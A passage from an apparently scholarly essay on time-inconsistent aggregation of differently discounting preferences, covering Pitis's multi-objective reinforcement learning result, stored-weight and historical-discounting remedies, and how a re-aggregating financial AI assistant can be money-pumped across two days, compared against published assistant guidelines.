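| Patient party, factor 0.8 | −10.75 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Aggregate, factor 0.65 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both parties accept the package, but the impatient party wants only the loan and the patient party wants only the investment.

Economists use the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that rests on conflicting reasons, and some deny that it should bind a group. The objection is strongest when people disagree about facts. Suppose one member of a couple likes rain and believes a town is wet, while the other likes sunshine and believes it is dry. Both want to move there, but at least one of them is wrong, and they would stop agreeing if they looked up the rainfall.

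A mathematical resemblance between discounting and probability links Jackson and Yariv's theorem to Mongin's. If the two were alike in more than their mathematics, the swap would be like the move, and the pair could reasonably reject the swap.

The reply is that the parties do not disagree about the facts. Both know exactly what will arrive on each day, and neither would withdraw on learning more. They differ in how much they care about later utility. A buyer and a seller also value things differently, since one prefers the goods and the other prefers the money, but few people would call their agreement spurious.

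This reply succeeds for the parties as Jackson and Yariv describe them, but not for every difference in patience. Suppose both parties care equally about every day they live to see, and discount only because they might die. The impatient party puts the chance of surviving each day at 50 percent, the patient party puts it at 80 percent, and the true chance is 65 percent. The swap is then worth −1 at the true odds, so the aggregate is right to reject it. The same would apply if discount factors were estimates of how much later life objectively matters, a view of values that Pettigrew rejects. Weitzman's economists may also have disagreed partly about facts, which makes their unanimity less authoritative than the pair's.

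The objection does give a reason for requiring unanimity only on dated rewards. A choice between two dated rewards involves a single delay, so the parties cannot trade concessions across delays. If both refuse to wait, it is because the later reward is too small to justify the delay.

But it isn't clear why a bargain that both parties understand should count for less than agreement on each of its parts when they differ only in values. Rejecting the swap leaves each party 1.25 utiles worse off, and neither of them would have borne the loss of 1 that the aggregate avoids. If the pair already had a right to the swap, it would give up as much as 1 utile today to get rid of it, leaving each party up to 2.25 worse off. The pair could stick to its plans without overruling both parties by updating the weights instead. The benefit of a single factor is that the pair's degree of patience stays the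 same over time.

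## Reinforcement learning with objectives that discount differently

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number expressing how good the designer considers the result. The agent learns to maximize the sum of its rewards, usually multiplying each by a fixed discount factor for every step of delay. A reward has the Markov property if it depends only on the current state and action. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) notes that if the next state also depends only on these, the agent can choose well by looking only at its current state. For example, a robot deciding how to leave a room doesn't need to remember which door it came in by.

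Many agents have several objectives, such as finishing a delivery quickly and preserving the battery for years. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts all its objectives at the same rate, whereas *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each objective its own discount factor. Pitis asks whether a single Markovian reward can combine objectives that discount differently. Each objective is a party in the earlier sense, and the agent's overall ranking is the aggregate.

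### Work and play

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. A day of play gives 0.5 utiles to an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3 utiles to an objective with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weight. Playing every day is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00, and working every day is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20.

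No plan does better, because play is worth more than work only on the first day.

| Day | Value of playing, judged on day 0 | Value of working, judged on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

An agent that re-aggregates with equal weights every morning is always in the first row. Each day it plays and plans to work from the next day on, so it never works. It scores 1.00, the worst of the three results.

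The agent chooses naively here, but predicting its later choices would not change what it does. Playing today doesn't affect what it does tomorrow, so playing is best today whatever it predicts. Yet on each of these mornings it prefers working forever, worth 3.00, to playing forever, worth 1.00.

An agent that looks only at its current state also can't follow the best plan. The state never changes in this example, so the agent has to treat every day alike. If it plays with the same probability p each day, its expected score is p + 3(1 − p), which is highest, at 3.00, when it works every day. To get 3.20, it has to know whether it has already had its day of play.

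### Why one Markovian reward is not enough

Pitis proves that this problem extends beyond adding utilities with equal weight. In the proof, the objectives and the aggregate each rank lotteries over possible futures, and each ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes. The aggregate must be time consistent. It must also be indifferent between two futures that are equally good for every objective (Pareto indifference), and its ranking of futures must depend only on the current state (the Markov property). No aggregate can generally meet these conditions when the objectives' discount factors differ.

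The proof relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the parties and the aggregate all maximize expected utility and the aggregate satisfies Pareto indifference, the aggregate must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, apart from an added constant. Let Vᵢ(F) be the value of a future F to objective i. The aggregate then ranks futures by

w₁·V₁(F) + w₂·V₂(F) + …

Now suppose the agent first takes some action that leaves it in the same state, and F follows a day later. As in the derivation of the weight-updating rule, the delay multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor, so before acting the agent ranks the possible futures by

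w₁δ₁·V₁(F) + w₂δ₂·V₂(F) + …

Time consistency requires both sums to rank all futures and lotteries the same way. If futures can differ in their value to one objective without differing in their value to the others, this is possible only if the second set of weights is a multiple of the first. There must then be a number δ, the aggregate's discount factor, such that wᵢδᵢ = δwᵢ for every objective. Every objective with a nonzero weight must therefore have discount factor δ.

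The conflict appears in the work-and-play example if the agent can also rest, which earns nothing. Playing forever is worth 1.00, and so is a lottery that gives a one-third chance of working forever and otherwise a life of rest, so the equal-weight aggregate is indifferent between them. If both come after a day of rest, playing is worth 0.5 and the lottery 0.9. The agent therefore plans to choose the lottery, but by the next day it is indifferent again.

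An agent can avoid the conflict by using different weights in different states, provided it never returns to the same state. When it moves from one room to another, for example, its weights can change in proportion to the discount factors. If it can return to the first room, the original weights have to apply there again, but the changed weights will not match them unless the discount factors are equal. Any problem can be put in a form where states never repeat by making the date part of the state.

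Jackson and Yariv prove a similar result with a different argument. Their parties all evaluate the same stream without uncertainty, and the proof needs the three-period swap to rule out a compromise discount factor. Pitis's setting includes lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem applies and the aggregate has to be a weighted sum from the start. An action there can also reward one objective without affecting the others, as a day of play does.

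Pareto indifference applies only to ties, unlike Jackson and Yariv's unanimity condition. On its own, it allows an objective to have a zero or even negative weight. An aggregate that follows a single objective meets all of Pitis's conditions, just as a dictatorship meets Jackson and Yariv's. Ruling out such an aggregate requires a further condition that every objective count.

If the state contains neither the date nor a record of past rewards, a Markovian aggregate ranks futures the same way whenever it is in that state. This amounts to time invariance, which Millner and Heal thought Jackson and Yariv had assumed implicitly. An agent can be time consistent and respect Pareto indifference if its reward can depend on history.

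### Storing the weights

The history that matters can be compressed into one number per objective. The agent stores a number yᵢ for objective i, starting at the weight wᵢ, and after each step replaces it by

yᵢ · δᵢ/δ,

where δ is the aggregate's own discount factor. The agent's reward at each step is the sum of the objectives' rewards, each multiplied by its stored number. This puts the weight-updating rule into a form that a learning algorithm can use.

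If δ is 0.9 in the work-and-play example, the stored number for work stays at 1 and the number for play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 every day.

| Day | Stored number for play | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.154 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximizes these rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 plays once and then works forever. The reward for playing depends on the agent's history, because the same action earns less on day 1 than on day 0. But if the state includes the stored numbers, the reward is Markovian again and standard algorithms work. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a general theory of this technique, in which an enlarged state summarizes the parts of the past that affect the agent's preferences.

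Pitis leaves open how to set δ. The choice doesn't affect the agent's behavior as long as the list of objectives is fixed and the agent follows the updating rule exactly. With δ = 0.5, the number for play stays at 1 and the number for work grows by a factor of 1.8 a day, but the ratio between them on any given day is the same as with any other δ. One could also vary δ so that the stored numbers keep the same total. With equal starting weights, δ would then be 0.7 on the first day and about 0.757 on the second.

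The choice of δ does matter when a designer adds a new objective. Suppose the new objective is added on day ten with a weight of 1. If δ is 0.9, the weight on work is still 1, so the two objectives count equally. If δ is 0.5, the weight on work has grown to about 357, so the new objective hardly counts. The rule for updating old objectives therefore doesn't determine how much a new one should matter.

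### Commitment for N steps and historical discounting

Under the updating rule, the most patient objective gradually comes to dominate. This may be acceptable for one short task, but Pitis is also concerned with agents that serve successive generations. A permanent plan would apply the first generation's weights to every later generation, and an endless series of generations, like an endless list of selves, can't all have equal weight. Pitis therefore considers two compromises that give up some time consistency.

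The first is to make a plan with the starting weights, commit to it for N steps, then restore the starting weights and plan again. If N is 1, the agent re-aggregates at every decision. In the work-and-play example, an agent with N = 7 plays on the first day of each week and works on the other six.

Historical discounting makes the return to the starting weights gradual. The agent continues to take past evaluations into account, but they count for less as they recede into the past. A simple way to do this is to replace each stored number by

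η · yᵢ · δᵢ/δ + (1 − η) · wᵢ,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the past binds the agent. If η is 0, the agent re-aggregates at every step, and if η is 1, it follows the permanent plan. For values in between, a new evaluation enters with a share of 1 − η and loses influence as time passes.

The next table applies both compromises to work and play, with starting weights of 1 and δ = 0.9. It shows the scores the agent would give on the first day.

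| Rule | Days on which the agent plays | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Re-aggregate daily | every day | 1.00 |
| Commit for 2 days at a time | every second day | 2.09 |
| Commit for 7 days at a time | every seventh day | 2.93 |
| Commit for 30 days at a time | every thirtieth day | 3.19 |
| Historical discounting, η = 0.5 | every day | 1.00 |
| Historical discounting, η = 0.8 | the first two days | 3.18 |
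| Historical discounting, η = 0.95 | the first day | 3.20 |
| Permanent plan | the first day | 3.20 |

Even a two-day commitment more than doubles the score, but the agent has to commit for at least nine days at a time to do better than working every day. Historical discounting changes behavior here only when η is above 0.6, because at lower η the agent's value for play never falls below its value for work.

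Play keeps some influence under historical discounting, despite the method's high scores. With η = 0.8, the stored number for play settles at 0.36 instead of shrinking toward zero. If a festival on day ten makes playing worth 1 utile instead of 0.5, the agent values playing at 0.36 and working at 0.3, so it takes the day off. On day 0, it would have planned to work during the festival. Under the permanent plan, the festival would count for only about 0.003.

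The results also depend on δ, even though δ does not affect the permanent plan. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the agent plays for two days and then works forever, whereas with δ = 0.9 it plays every day. Mixing in the starting weights has the same effect as adding new objectives, because the influence of the additions depends on how large the stored numbers have become. Calling a given η a compromise between the generations therefore means little unless δ is also fixed.

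The impossibility theorem does not determine the right N or η. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists a related question among its open problems and suggests that a society might discount past outcomes or consider only a recent window, since how it allocated a resource ten years ago may have no bearing on what it should do now. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) also leaves open how an agent should combine several people's interests over time, but suggests looking at familiar arrangements such as taking turns and queuing. The weekly day of play is one such arrangement.

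Pitis extends both the impossibility result and the stored-number remedy to agents that choose their actions at random. He claims that his main argument follows from principles of rational choice, but he does not claim this for the extension.

### Computing the best plan

Computer scientists have since worked out how to find the best plan efficiently. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that acts for several people, called its principals, and maximizes the sum of their discounted rewards. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues distinguish this from Pitis's work, which they describe as being about several discount factors for the same agent, although Pitis has both multiple objectives and multiple stakeholders in mind.

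In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's annual discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

| Strategy | Value to Alice, $ million | Value to Bob, $ million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
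| Wait two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Wait three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Waiting two years is no one's first choice, but it gives the highest total. An agent that re-aggregates every year would always plan to expand in two years and so would never expand. Even if it predicted this, it would not expand at once, because never expanding gives a higher total.

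Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent can always achieve the highest total with a strategy that depends only on its current state and the number of steps it has taken. A step counter can replace the stored numbers because the updated weights depend only on elapsed time.

Their algorithm first finds the long-run strategy that is best for the most patient principal, breaking ties in favor of the next most patient. It then calculates what each principal would gain or lose if the agent departed from that strategy in a given state. These gains and losses shrink with time, and those of impatient principals shrink fastest. After enough steps, no departure can raise the total, so the agent can follow the long-run strategy from then on. The algorithm works backward from this point to find the best action at each earlier step.

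If the discount factors are not too close together, the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In tests on randomly generated problems with two principals and up to 2,000 states, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. If the factors are nearly equal, the patient principal can take many steps to prevail. In one example with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the algorithm has to consider 762 steps. Leaving out the counter doesn't simplify the calculation. Bahmani and colleagues show that deciding whether a strategy based only on the current state can reach a given total is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving all such problems.

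The same issue arises when researchers try to make agents discount hyperbolically. In 2019, William Fedus and his colleagues trained agents to estimate future rewards under many exponential discount factors and combined the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. An agent that uses the same combination at every step behaves like Jackson and Yariv's evenly mixed population when that population re-aggregates. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) object that the resulting policy is time inconsistent. They let the combination change over time and report faster learning and better results in a simple environment, as well as improvements on Atari games.

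These papers show that an agent can follow the permanent plan in practice. But Bahmani and colleagues measure success by the total as judged at the start, and the time-consistent agents of Moghimi and colleagues also pursue their initial objective. Neither approach gives a reason to give later judgments less weight, so neither weakens the case for Pitis's compromises.

### Principals with different beliefs

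An agent's weights may also have to shift because its principals disagree about facts. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) builds on a result derived in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017).

They imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 utiles from a whole cake, 20 from half and nothing from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 utiles, so both prefer this to an even split.

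To keep the bargain, the robot must change the weights once it has seen the cake. If it sees red and still weights Alice and Bob equally, it will split the cake, because two halves are worth 40 utiles in total and a whole cake only 30. If it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to seeing red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

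Desai and colleagues prove that if an agent's policy is Pareto optimal as the principals judge it beforehand, the agent must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed. They compare this to settling a bet. If the principals have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed. Different discount factors would not change this, because each principal's utility function covers the whole sequence of events and already includes any discounting, counted from the start.

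In the experiment, an agent moves across a grid with two goals. Principal 1 wants it to reach the first goal and believes that its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wants it to reach the second and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. Each successful move therefore multiplies Principal 2's relative weight by 0.8. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second goal, then turned toward the first after eight moves, when Principal 2's relative weight had fallen to about 17 percent of its starting value. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed and Principal 1's weight immediately dropped to zero.

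The arithmetic resembles discounting at 0.8 per step, but parties who know each other's discount factors can calculate every future weight on the first day, and the principals here can't predict the shift that way. On the grid, the second principal expected a failed move to decide the outcome in its favor, and its forecast of its own reward stayed high until the agent turned. Desai and colleagues recognize that a losing principal may then be tempted to stop cooperating.

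The agreement about the cake is also an example of spurious unanimity. If the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green, the bet gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 utiles each, whereas an even split would have given them 20 each.

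## An assistant that re-aggregates its user's wishes at every decision

An AI assistant that manages someone's money or calendar often has to choose between what she wants now and what she will get by waiting. Suppose its user has the two motives of the running example, an impatient one with a daily discount factor of 0.5 and a patient one with a factor of 0.8. At each decision, the assistant adds the motives' discounted utilities with equal weights and picks the option with the larger sum, ignoring its earlier sums. This can leave both motives worse off, even though it seems fair to both.

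### Two swaps

The user is due to receive 10 utiles on day 1. On day 0, a trader offers to replace them with 15 utiles on day 2 for an immediate fee of 0.1 utiles. The motives share all their consumption, so the fee lowers each motive's utility by 0.1 and the sum by 0.2. On day 1, the trader offers the 10 utiles back, again for a fee of 0.1.

| Decision | Value to impatient motive | Value to patient motive | Sum |
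|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: keep the 10 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Day 0: swap for the 15 | 3.65 | 9.5 | 13.15 |
| Day 1: keep the 15 | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Day 1: swap back to the 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |

The assistant accepts both offers. The user loses 0.1 utiles on day 0 and gets 9.9 on day 1, instead of losing nothing and getting 10. She is worse off on both days, so not trading would have been better under either motive's discount factor, or any other. Valued on day 0, her outcome is worth 4.85 instead of 5 under the impatient motive's discount factor, and 7.82 instead of 8 under the patient one's.

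Neither decision violated unanimity. In the first swap, the patient motive gained 1.5 and the impatient one lost 1.35. In the second, the impatient motive gained 2.4 and the patient one lost 2.1. Discounted to day 0, though, the impatient motive gains only 1.2 from the second swap, less than the 1.35 it lost in the first, and the patient motive loses 1.68, more than the 1.5 it gained.

The trader could charge almost 0.175 utiles for the first swap and almost 0.25 for the second, and could repeat this with the user's next reward. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three trades and ends up with the computer he started with. Alex's preferences form a loop at a single moment, whereas the assistant's ranking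 has no loop on either day and the user loses only because the ranking changes overnight.

The same entry discusses a closer parallel, John Broome's treatment of the story of Abraham. If nothing settles whether Abraham should obey God or save his son Isaac, he can reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged Isaac's trust in him. Unanimity similarly leaves the user's options unranked. Both of her motives favor 10 utiles without fees over 10 with fees, but only one favors these over the 15. A safeguard that blocks a trade only when both motives weigh against it would therefore allow both swaps.

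The assistant could also remember what it gave up, as the two people in Hammond's example about unanimity had to. It would then refuse to swap back, because the result would be worse for both motives than an option it had on day 0. But this rule is too strict when something unexpected happens. A traveler who falls ill and pays to cancel her hotel is worse off than if she had never booked, but canceling may still be her best option.

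### What each design gives up

An assistant with stored weights would multiply each motive's weight by that motive's discount factor overnight. On day 1, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.8. Keeping the 15 would score 13.35 and swapping back would score 12.87, so the assistant would refuse the second swap.

Stored weights produce a higher total by favoring the patient motive. The impatient motive gets 3.65 as judged on day 0, compared with 4.85 from swapping twice. Of these outcomes, only never trading is better for both motives than swapping twice.

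A commitment that expires gives more mixed results. Suppose the assistant updates its weights for two days at a time and then makes them equal again. If a two-day period starts on day 0, the assistant refuses the second swap. If day 0 is the last day of a period, the weights become equal overnight and the assistant makes both swaps. With longer commitments, resets happen between swaps less often, but a trader who knows when the weights reset can time the offers. Historical discounting has no reset date, but it blocks the second swap only if it brings the impatient motive's weight below 0.875 times the patient motive's weight by day 1.

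An assistant that plans around its own reversals, like Hammond's sophisticated chooser, would predict on day 0 that it would later swap back. Swapping twice is worth 12.67 in all and keeping the 10 is worth 13, so it turns down the first offer, even though the plan it likes best, swapping only once, is worth 13.15. If it isn't sure the trader will return, it accepts the first offer whenever the chance of a second is below about 31 percent. If the trader does then return, the result is worse by both motives than keeping the 10.

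Foresight can also leave both motives worse off without a second fee. Suppose that on day 0 the assistant can choose a flexible claim, which pays either 10 utiles on day 1 or 15 on day 2, or a locked payment of 14.7 on day 2. It predicts that it would take the 10 from the flexible claim, which makes that claim worth 13 to the two motives combined on day 0. It chooses the locked payment, which is worth about 13.08. Yet both motives would rather have the 15 that the flexible claim offered, so the assistant has in effect given up 0.3 utiles to stop itself from taking the 10 on day 1.

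In the remaining design, the assistant asks the user to confirm any reversal. If she weighs her motives equally on day 1, she will approve the second swap for the same reason the assistant would have made it. Showing her the whole sequence of trades might make her hesitate. But she could correctly reply that the first fee is gone either way, and that she now has to decide only whether to pay the second.

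| Design | Swaps made | Impatient motive | Patient motive | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-aggregation | both | 4.85 | 7.82 | keeping to plans |
| Stored weights | first only | 3.65 | 9.50 | equal weight for the impatient motive later |
| Two-day commitment starting on day 0 | first only | 3.65 | 9.50 | protection when the weights reset |
| Planning around reversals | neither | 5.00 | 8.00 | the best plan, unless it can be locked in |
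| Asking the user | first only, or both | 3.65 or 4.85 | 9.50 or 7.82 | the user's time |

### New information and changes of mind

Refusing to swap back makes sense if the only change is that a day has passed. But suppose the assistant learns on day 1 that the 15 utiles may never arrive. With stored weights, it should swap back if the chance of delivery falls below about 96 percent, because the 15 are then worth less than 12.87. In doing so, it applies the user's original priorities to new facts.

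The user may also change her priorities. Suppose she decides on day 1 that her impatient motive should have had 1.5 times the patient one's weight in the original plan. After updating, the impatient motive has a weight of 0.75 and the patient one 0.8. Keeping the 15 then scores 15.225 and swapping back scores 15.345, so the assistant should swap. An assistant that stores weights can therefore accommodate a change of mind, but it has to recognize that one has occurred.

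On day 0, the assistant can forecast what an equal-weight sum would favor on day 1 if nothing else changed. The forecast includes the swap back to the 10. If the user asks for that swap, her request is only weak evidence of a change of mind, because the passage of time would have been enough to produce it. A request to wait even longer would be stronger evidence, because it is not in the forecast.

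The assistant could also ask on day 1 about the same choice one day later, between 10 utiles on day 2 and 15 on day 3. If only time has passed, the user will want the immediate 10 but still plan to wait for the 15 in the postponed choice. If she would take the 10 in both choices, her priorities or circumstances have probably changed. The assistant would miss smaller changes this way, because her answer about the later pair changes only once the impatient motive has at least 1.28 times the weight of the patient one.

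In Halevy's experiment, very few of the students who reversed their earlier choices fitted the textbook pattern of present bias, which is a reason not to assume that a reversal is due to time alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but spends the money on one more trivial indulgence whenever an opportunity to save approaches. If she had really decided that retirement mattered less, she would probably stop planning to save as well. An assistant could notice over several months whether she keeps planning to save, but it could hardly tell from one decision.

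The assistant could ask what has changed, and whether she would have planned differently on day 0 if she had known. An unexpected bill would pass this test, while the reward becoming available would not. But she answers on day 1, when she may be looking for a reason to take the 10.

A user can also regret a series of choices even if her preferences never change. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Yet he would rather stay at 0 than end at 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. Storing his original weights wouldn't help, because his preferences are the same every week. He needs to choose a stopping point in advance. A user whose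 assistant approves many small purchases one at a time might need to do the same.

### Paternalism

The obvious objection to stored weights is that they are paternalistic. If the user weighs her motives equally on day 1, she wants the 10 utiles, but the assistant would withhold them because of how she weighed her motives the day before. Re-aggregation seems to respect her current wishes.

But re-aggregation is not neutral either. It overrides the plan she made on day 0 and, measured from that day, raises the impatient motive's weight by 60 percent relative to the patient one's. She may never have asked for this. If the assistant studies each motive separately, it still can't find out whether to update the weights or restore them, because each motive's choices are compatible with either rule, as Millner and Heal point out.

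This reply is most convincing when the assistant acts on its own initiative, because it then needs some rule for combining the user's wishes. It is less convincing when she explicitly asks for the 10 utiles on day 1. If the assistant refuses, it is using its control of her account against her, and she bears the consequences. Refusal is easier to justify if she asked the assistant beforehand to hold her to the plan, just as Strotz chose to have his salary paid over twelve months.

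A reasonable assistant would therefore keep the stored weights while it carries out a plan on its own. If the user asked to reverse the plan, it would show her what she would lose and then do as she asked, unless she had arranged otherwise. This approach suits a task with a clear end, such as saving for a trip. Millner and Heal find time consistency most compelling when the cumulative outcome over a period is what matters.

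Pitis raises a more intrusive possibility, which he leaves to future work, that there is an objective time preference an agent should use in place of each party's own. The same discount factor would then apply to everyone, and the conflict would disappear. But for a single user, this would disregard her impatience from the start, whereas stored weights at least count it equally in the original plan.

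### What developers ask of their assistants

Some assistants can already spend their users' money. OpenAI's *Release notes* explain how to add a payment card for an agent to use, and warn that some websites may not support purchases by agents.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one of equal authority. If on day 1 the user asks for the 10 utiles back, the model should therefore follow her new request. This differs from re-aggregation because the model follows her latest message without weighing her motives afresh. If she sends no new message, her original instruction stands, so the assistant has no obvious mandate to undo the first swap. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant, taking into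 account how much time has passed.

OpenAI also wants its models to help users with their long-term goals, but not to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. A model may push back politely when a request seems against the user's interests, but it should respect her final decision. This is close to warning the user about the second swap and then making it if she insists.

OpenAI requires an agreed scope of autonomy for tasks an assistant carries out by itself, covering, for example, how much the assistant may spend and when it must ask for approval. A spending limit of 0.1 utiles would allow the first swap and block the second. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. The timer is safer than a commitment that ends with a return to equal weights, because the assistant can't reverse the plan by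 itself once the timer runs out.

Asking the user about every reversal has a weakness. In the same guidelines, OpenAI warns that requiring several confirmations for trivial actions could train people to approve everything automatically. A user who has approved twenty harmless purchases that morning may not look closely at the second swap.

OpenAI's preference for reversible actions is harder to reconcile with keeping to plans. Reversibility is useful when an assistant has misunderstood an instruction, because it can undo what it did. But the trader can exploit the user on day 1 only because the first swap can be reversed. A locked payment would protect her plan, but an assistant that generally favors reversible actions would have a reason not to choose one unless she asked for it.

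Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgment. Anthropic asks its assistant, Claude, to consider what users want immediately, the deeper goals behind their requests, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term flourishing, but gives no formula for balancing these. Anthropic also warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, but it doesn't want Claude to be paternalistic or assume too much about what someone "really" wants.

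Anthropic says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The user would reject the double swap whether she reflected on day 0 or day 1, since she loses on both days. But the assistant can't use this standard to decide whether to aim for the 10 utiles or the 15, because on day 0 she might endorse waiting and on day 1 she might endorse taking the 10.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but it thinks rules make sense when a lack of firm commitments would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. The trader has this incentive, so Anthropic's approach offers a case for a simple rule that the assistant should not pay repeatedly to reverse the same decision unless it has new information.

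Models don't always follow such guidelines. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are averages over many kinds of behavior, so we can infer little from them about how either model handles a user's earlier plans. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern relationships with teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about what a model can do, not conflicts between a user's short-term and long-term wishes.

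### Memory without weights

An assistant can remember facts about a user without storing the weights behind her plans. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for the Giants' roster, and the assistant knows which team she means because it remembers that she supports the San Francisco Giants. An assistant could similarly remember that a user wants to save for a house, but that wouldn't determine how much weight to give the house when she considers an expensive holiday six months later.

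The assistant can also lose the plan itself. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system shortens the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant information. The user may not know which parts the model can still access. If the messages about her original plan are cut, the effect may be much like dropping a past self.

The overnight updating of weights and the threshold of 0.875 are features of the example and don't describe existing products. Today's assistants don't calculate an explicit weighted sum of their users' motives. A language model generates a response from the text it receives. It isn't given two discount factors for each user, and it can't observe the user's motives separately.

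The example's main warning still holds, because the loss depends only on the two trades, not on how the assistant decided to make them. Any assistant that pays to exchange the 10 utiles for the 15 and then pays to change back leaves its user worse off than if it had done nothing.

Part of the theoretical argument also still applies. If a model receives the same description of a user and her options on two different days, with no date and no record of an earlier plan, it has no basis for treating the days differently, so its choices are time invariant apart from random variation. Jackson and Yariv's result then implies that the model must break some plans if its choices also respect unanimity, do more than follow a single motive, and meet the theorem's other assumptions. Giving the model a memory of the earlier plan removes the time invariance and makes time consistency possible, but the model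 still has to use the memory in the right way.

Researchers could test for this by adapting Halevy's design. They would describe a user with conflicting motives to an assistant and present the trader's two offers in separate sessions, sometimes with a record of the first session and sometimes without. They would need to repeat the test many times, because a model may answer the same question differently. They should also run a version in which both rewards are still a week away at the second session. If the assistant swaps back just as often in that version, how soon the 10 utiles arrive cannot explain the reversal.

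An assistant that shows a clear pattern of present bias may be combining motives with different discount factors, or it may have learned to imitate the impatience in the human writing it was trained on. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the assistant descriptions of users whose motives are all equally patient. Reversals caused by aggregation should then disappear, while an imitated bias would probably remain.
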